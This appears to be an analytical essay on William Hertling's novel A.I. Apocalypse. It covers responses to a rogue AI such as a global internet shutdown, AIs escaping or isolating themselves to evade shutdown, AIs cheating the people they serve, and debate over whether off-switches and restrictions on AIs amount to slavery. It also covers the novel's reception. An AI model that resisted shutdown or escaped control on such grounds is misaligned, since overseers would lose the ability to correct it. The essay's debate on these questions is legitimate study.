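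RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown as an extreme response to an AI that has spread around the world. It also considers specialized AI tools and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would burn out electronics over a wide area. Hertling's characters use close equivalents of the AI tools and the shutdown, since ELOPe fights the Phage before the Mesh goes down. None of the three options is sure to work, and any of them could seriously harm bystanders.

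The shutdown in the novel is bearable partly because the Phage have already brought so much to a halt that people have less to lose than on an ordinary day. Shutting AIs down becomes more harmful as people and AIs get along better. By *The Turing Exception*, AI supports about 80 percent of the world economy. The United States bans all but weak, obedient AI, and Fourmilab describes an economic disaster in which a substantial part of the population dies.

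A shutdown might also fail to stop a hostile AI. If ELOPe escaped in 2025, as the fourth novel suggests, a hostile AI could have escaped too. The rogue AI of the third novel deliberately isolates itself from the global network, so losing the network would hardly affect it. Tomašev and colleagues favor partly separate markets that keep a crisis from spreading, and engineers could likewise build the network in sections that they can disconnect one at a time. The Mesh has one supplier and one password, so people can only shut down all of it. To judge whether a complete shutdown is ever worth it, planners would need to know how long hospitals and food distribution can run without a network and how quickly people could rebuild one.

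### Licenses, reputation and the charge of slavery

The Institute for Applied Ethics tries to keep AIs well behaved without a shutdown, and it has good reason not to rely on reputation alone. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that earns more business as its reputation grows, but can at any time cheat its customers and start again from a worse position, perhaps under a new name. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also leads customers to trust the agent with more money, which it could steal. The agent stays honest only if the business it would lose, plus the cost of starting over, is worth more than the theft.

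This is a serious problem for the Phage, which constantly copy themselves and change. A disgraced Phage could escape its reputation by sending out a slightly different copy, unless the other tribes refused to deal with newcomers. The Institute's licenses could help by tying each AI to a lasting identity. Gatta and colleagues also consider requiring a deposit that cheats would forfeit, though this would make honest business more expensive.

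Neither measure stops an AI that no longer needs anyone's approval. The rogue in *The Last Firewall* gets free this way, and one such AI nearly wipes out humanity, so the system would have to work every time. The Institute is also politically fragile. People accept superhuman AI in return for the economic boom, but the growing People's Party wants to end that bargain and protests in the streets.

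Keeping AIs subordinate might be unjust even if it were safe. In his review of that novel, Walker accepts that losing control of a superior intelligence could end humanity. But he points out that keeping intelligent beings subordinate and forbidding them to act in their own interest is slavery. He wonders how people will answer when an AI asks, "By what right?"

Self-defense is the obvious justification for restricting AIs, and after the war of 2025 it is a strong one. But it better justifies restraining an AI that threatens people than restricting every AI from the moment it exists. Requiring a license doesn't by itself make an AI a slave, since people need one to drive or practice medicine. But a licensed driver can refuse a job, keep her wages and appeal if she loses her license. Whether the Institute's AIs are slaves depends largely on whether they can do the same.

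In *The Turing Exception*, American law allows only AIs that are entirely subordinate to human commands. After a disaster in Miami, a worldwide limit also reduces the most powerful AIs to a fraction of the intelligence they remember having. Walker asks what AIs could still have to negotiate about once people have crippled and enslaved them. Barnett also warns that limiting AIs' role in society could end in disaster. In this part of the series, treating AIs unjustly makes people less safe.

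Some legal scholars think people can keep an off-switch without treating AIs as slaves. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) compares the problem to conflicts between human rights, which courts settle by weighing one right against another and following a fair procedure. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm. That is plausible for a program with a complete saved copy. A Phage multi-host entity spread over a changing cluster might have no such copy, in which case shutting down the Mesh would kill it. A pause is also harmful if nobody plans to end it. The American ban leaves millions of uploaded human minds in stasis, and Walker counts them among the losses.

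*Against Coercion* goes further and would give each AI permanent ownership of the computing resources it needs to exist. For the Phage, that would mean keeping every computer they had stolen. Salib and Goldstein's plan suits Hertling's world better, because an AI could earn computing time by doing useful work for the computers' owners. They don't think a right not to be switched off would keep the peace on its own, since it would help AIs by making people worse off, and people would be tempted to withdraw it. Their plan requires people to decide only whether AIs respond to incentives, not whether they are conscious. Walker's question is harder to avoid, because "slavery" is the wrong word for controlling the Phage if they have no interests that anyone can harm, and nobody in the novel has a way to test whether they do.

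Thompson also considers the reverse case, in which an AI enslaves people. He argues that a patient superintelligence would give the people it owned food, health care and education because they would then produce more. Few people would accept good treatment as an answer to "By what right?", and an AI that the Institute kept well supplied with electricity might not accept it either.

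## Who read the novel and how they judged it

Judging by its reviewers, the novel's readers were mainly programmers, technology entrepreneurs and regular science fiction readers, and most of them enjoyed it. There seem to be no public sales figures. When Hertling read from the book at the 2013 South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Texas, the schedule described his novels as "Amazon top five bestselling technothrillers." Amazon's rankings change so often that a book could earn that description with one day of strong sales, so reader ratings are a better guide.

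### Ratings

By February 2026, 4,003 people had rated the novel on Goodreads. About three quarters gave it four or five stars (1,383 gave it five, 1,663 four, 764 three, 150 two and 43 one). By May the total had risen by only seven, so the boom in real AI has apparently not brought the book many new readers.

The Goodreads figures below compare the novel with the rest of its series and three better-known books. *Daemon* is Daniel Suarez's thriller about software that carries out a dead game designer's plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the filmmaker James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* are nonfiction books about the dangers of advanced AI.

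| Book | Average rating | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| *Avogadro Corp* | 3.83 | 6,345 |
| *A.I. Apocalypse* | 4.05 | 4,010 |
| *The Last Firewall* | 4.00 | 3,623 |
| *The Turing Exception* | 4.13 | 1,967 |
| *Daemon* | 4.16 | 48,877 |
| *Superintelligence* | 3.85 | 21,213 |
| *Our Final Invention* | 3.72 | 3,932 |

*A.I. Apocalypse* has about as many ratings as Barrat's book, which is respectable for a self-published sequel, but *Daemon* has twelve times as many. Its average rating is probably a little high, because people who disliked *Avogadro Corp* had no reason to read the sequel. Free copies lowered the average by reaching people who wouldn't normally read this kind of book. One reader, Tracy, doesn't usually choose science fiction, got her copy free or for 99 cents, and disliked it.

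Goodreads users have also voted the novel into second place on a list of books about AI and the singularity, behind *Daemon* and ahead of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book in fourth place has only 56 ratings, so a few enthusiastic voters can evidently push a title far up the list.

### What readers liked and disliked

Most of the complaints are about the writing. Rushi, who enjoyed the AI civilization and gave the book three and a half stars, found the characters hard to care about and wrote that they seem to be "quoting from wikipedia" instead of conversing. Jerry Ward, who had given the first novel five stars, skipped a few pages that were too technical for him. Tracy skipped paragraphs at first and whole pages later, partly because the characters explain the same situation several times to different people. Kelly knew some of the unexplained terms only because she had studied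 programming at school. Others had no trouble with the technical material, and Mark thought a less technical reader would follow everything.

Michael Wood wrote the harshest review, giving the book one star after mostly skimming it. He can't believe that Leon would risk his future over an email from an uncle he has met once, but he leaves out the mob's threat. Wood also mocks a future in which people still use email, and Tracy objects that they still play games on their phones. Both reviewers assumed that the story takes place several decades ahead, but Hertling had 2025 in mind, and people still did these things in the real 2025. Wood's objection to the compulsory collision-avoidance systems is stronger. He thinks it would take 15 to 20 years to put them into every car, rather than the 13 Hertling allowed.

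Readers also disagree about the ending. Brandy Jennings felt the book "just kind of ended." Tracy, who had served in the military, found the conclusion too tidy and didn't believe the government would treat Leon as it does. Warwick gave the novel four out of five for its provocative ideas but thought it badly needed an editor and a proofreader. Kelly noticed that the typeface changes partway through the early chapters.

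Reviewers praised the AIs more than the human characters. One Goodreads reader liked ELOPe and thought the rest mediocre, and Wayland compared ELOPe's personality to that of Mike, the friendly computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Richard thought some of the conversations between AIs convincingly portrayed a world in which people only watch while others make the important decisions. In his Fourmilab review, John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, called the book a gripping thriller and thought its technical accuracy made even the outlandish scenes plausible.

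In *A.I. Books*, his annotated list of novels about AI, Hertling explains that he wanted to explore how AIs would interact, judge each other and make decisions. He admits he made them human enough to work as characters, but insists that their underlying systems of communication, decision making and trade are not human. He recommends the novel for its plausible account of how AI might emerge, but leaves it out of his overall top five, which includes *Daemon*.

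In 2018, Sten Tamkivi, an Estonian technology entrepreneur, wrote that the book "would be very good as a future scenario paper published by a think tank." He liked its points about the AIs' motives and the pace of events, but found the plot linear and the human characters' motives unbelievable. His judgment is fair, because a scenario paper needs a believable chain of events but doesn't need believable teenage characters. However, it would also lose the fast plot that kept many other readers up late.

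### The Prometheus Award

*A.I. Apocalypse* received one notable nomination, from members of the Libertarian Futurist Society, for the Prometheus Award for Best Novel. The award goes to fiction that stresses the importance of liberty. According to the society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (2013), the book was one of twelve nominees but not one of the five finalists. All five finalists came from established publishers, but Iain Banks's *The Hydrogen Sonata* was not a finalist either. Hertling didn't begrudge the finalists their places, since they included some of his favorite novels of the year.

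Wayland's review, published in the society's newsletter several months earlier, suggests a reason. He found much to think about in Hertling's first two novels but "little overt libertarian content." Libertarians might like that the Phage build a market without a government, but some of the Phage then use their freedom to attack everybody else.

Some accounts understate the nomination and others overstate it. *Avogadro Corp* won Foreword Reviews' science fiction book of the year, but Warwick wrote that neither of the first two novels was a candidate for an award, "and no wonder." Hertling's publicity has often called the whole series "award-winning," though *A.I. Apocalypse* doesn't appear to have won anything. Mitchell Friedman read it for another prize, the Endeavour Award, and had to ask his library to buy a copy.

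### Endorsements and interviews

The novel has fewer documented admirers in the technology industry than its advertising suggests. The South by Southwest schedule lists Brad Feld, Harper Reed and Amber Case as recommending it. Feld certainly does. But Hertling's *My Books* quotes Reed, the former technology chief of Barack Obama's campaign, praising a different novel, *The Last Firewall*. It also quotes praise for that book from Ben Huh, then head of the humor website company Cheezburger. Reed may have liked *A.I. Apocalypse* as well, but neither he nor Case seems to have published anything about it.

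The blurb beside the novel on Hertling's site may not have been written for it. *Status Archives* pairs *A.I. Apocalypse* with a line from the business author Gifford Pinchot III, who calls it highly entertaining and warns people not to start without time to finish. A longer version of the quotation appears elsewhere on Hertling's site as praise for the whole series, next to several quotations that are plainly about *Avogadro Corp*.

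Feld explained his enthusiasm at length in June 2012. He called Suarez and Hertling geniuses at "near-term science fiction" and required reading for anyone starting a technology company. He expected several crises between people and machines in his lifetime, was optimistic about the outcome, and thought the only way to prepare was to understand many different scenarios. He valued the novel as one of those scenarios, much as Tamkivi did later. Feld was not an entirely detached critic, as Hertling had written a guest post for his blog a few days earlier and later made him a minor character in *The Last Firewall*.

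The longest public conversations about Hertling's work took place on Singularity Weblog. Danaylov recorded an interview with Hertling and a panel discussion at the novelist Greg Bear's house near Seattle in November 2013, and released both in 2014. In the interview, he and Hertling discussed whether the singularity was more likely to begin in a hacker's garage or a military laboratory, and whether an AI apocalypse was plausible. On the panel, Bear, Hertling and the novelist Ramez Naam discussed evolution as a source of AI and the possibility of conflict with humans. Danaylov had read all four novels by the time he interviewed Hertling again in 2015.

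Other attention came from people already interested in the singularity. Giulio Prisco's 2013 review appeared on KurzweilAI, a website Ray Kurzweil founded. The exception is a review by Brian Barnett, a research assistant at the Potomac Institute, which studies science and technology policy. Writing for the institute, Barnett recommends the series as a way to think about AI's effects on government, law and the economy, and stresses that small accidents set everything off. His review is not evidence that the novel affected any policy.

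### Hertling's case for science fiction

In March 2014 Hertling published an essay on Danaylov's site, *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity*. He had met people in machine intelligence who scoffed at reading science fiction, and he wanted to change their minds. He agreed with them that the subject was serious. As evidence he cited Kurzweil, Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that studies the risks of advanced AI.

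Hertling argues that people learn more easily from a story than from a lecture because a story makes them less defensive. His example is *The Goal*, a novel about factory management that has sold more than two million copies and is assigned in business schools. Science fiction also gives readers practice in accepting a strange premise and working out what follows. He noticed that people new to the genre often got stuck on whether *Avogadro Corp* could happen, while regular readers went straight to the consequences. A novelist can also choose a setting that makes a hard idea clear, and he suggests that Stross's *Neptune's Brood* may teach people more about Bitcoin than any nonfiction.

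These are good reasons to think that fiction teaches effectively, but a reader with lowered defenses will absorb mistakes as easily as insights. Hertling answers that each novel gets different things wrong, so someone who reads many of them can identify the outliers. That fails if novels tend to make the same mistakes. For example, reading more novels would not correct for a shared bias toward dystopia. Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025), a blog post recommending fiction about AI, contains far more dystopias than utopias, and its author says this is because "utopia is boring to write about."

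He also thinks that familiarity prevents panic. Friendly robots such as Data from *Star Trek* have balanced the murderous ones, so the public had stayed calmer about AI than about genetically modified food. Whether that calm is a benefit depends on how dangerous AI is, and if Barrat is right, the public was already too calm.

The essay ends with a request that scientists stop dismissing singularity fiction and tell authors what they got right and wrong. Not everyone in the field dismissed fiction, and AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later set up something similar to what the essay requested. Its collection *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) includes draft stories written for the purpose, and the group invites criticism, "especially of departures from realism."

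Barrat's influence on Hertling is harder to trace. *A.I. Apocalypse* came out the year before *Our Final Invention*, so the book did not influence it. Danaylov lists "the impact of reading Our Final Invention" among the topics of the 2015 interview but doesn't report what Hertling said about it. The interview was about *The Turing Exception*, in which people limit how intelligent an AI may be. Barrat could have suggested that idea, but the third novel already had an institute that licensed every AI.

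### Readers concerned with AI risk

No alignment researcher appears to have discussed *A.I. Apocalypse* in print, although Hertling read the people who worried about AI risk. No post on LessWrong or the EA Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk debate the subject, seems to mention it either. Some of them may have read the novel without writing about it, but this evidence doesn't show that it influenced the field.

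The best-known suggestion that the book had a following inside an AI company comes from the novelist Eliot Peper, who wrote on Goodreads in February 2014 that it was "apparently" a cult hit at Google. He gave no source, and people would enjoy repeating such a rumor because Avogadro resembles Google. Peper may not have been neutral either, since Hertling's essay recommended his new novel a month later. Even if the book did have a following among Google's programmers, that would not show that anyone working on AI safety there had read it.

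The first novel, *Avogadro Corp*, has done slightly better with security specialists than *A.I. Apocalypse*, even though the sequel is about a computer virus. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, reviewed *Avogadro Corp* for the Cybersecurity Canon, a project that selects books for security professionals.

People worried about AI take an interest in fiction. The EA Forum's *Existential risk fiction*, an index of posts on the subject, gives three films as examples, including *Terminator* and *Don't Look Up*. On LessWrong, *When can Fiction Change the World?* examines how earlier fiction affected public policy, as preparation for novels its author planned to write to improve conversations about AI. One way fiction can affect policy is by radicalizing people who are already convinced, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did. *A.I. Apocalypse* is badly suited to that because its readers disagree about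 whether it is for or against living with AIs.

Self-publication and a small readership don't fully explain the neglect. Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a self-published novella about an all-powerful AI, has 5,910 ratings on Goodreads, fewer than *Avogadro Corp*, but the Educating Silicon list includes it and omits Hertling's novels. The list's author first heard of the novella when it turned up among the favorite books of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, whereas Hertling's best-known champion was a venture capitalist.
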